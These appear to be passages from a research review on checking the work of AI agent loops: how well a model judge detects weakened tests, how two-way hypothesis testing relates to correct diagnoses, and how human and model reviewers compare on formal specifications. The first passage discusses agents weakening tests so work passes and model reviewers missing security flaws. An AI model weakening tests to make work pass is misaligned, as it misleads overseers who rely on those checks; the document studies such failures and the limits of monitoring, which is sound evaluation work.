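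The 98% agreement rate is weak evidence that the judge can detect weakened tests, because such tests were rare. The judge and the person both identified only 7, so a judge that never reported any weakening would still have agreed with the person at least 96% of the time. The 7 disagreements may also include weakened tests that the judge missed. Most loops also have no developer's version for the judge to use. Adding a model reviewer to a test suite isn't always enough either. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that the two together failed to detect security flaws in repaired code.

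Testing rival hypotheses is the natural safeguard against wrong conclusions about causes. In Gogleva and colleagues' sessions, agents that had both raised and lowered the true cause identified it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. An agent that already suspects a gene is more likely to test it both ways, so this doesn't show that two-way tests cause better diagnoses. The experiment with the shared records is stronger evidence, and it suggests that a loop should work out what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the result, preferably with a simulator or other program. However, the predictions in that experiment came from the true simulator, which real research doesn't have.

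Reviewing what a loop has proved can take a person much less work than reviewing the whole proof. With LORIS, a reader has to examine the program and the asserted property but not the invariants, because Frama-C has checked those. Reading the statement can expose errors that a formal check misses, as it did once in the roundtrip study.

Chen and colleagues also compared human review with review by a model. GPT-5.6-luna had flagged 20 of their 73 withheld specifications as stricter than the task required. Three people, including the first author, reviewed 40 of the 73, including 11 of the 20 flagged ones. They upheld none of the 11 objections, but a majority of them found one other specification too strict. They looked only for excessive strictness, so the comparison doesn't show how often people would notice that a specification leaves something out.
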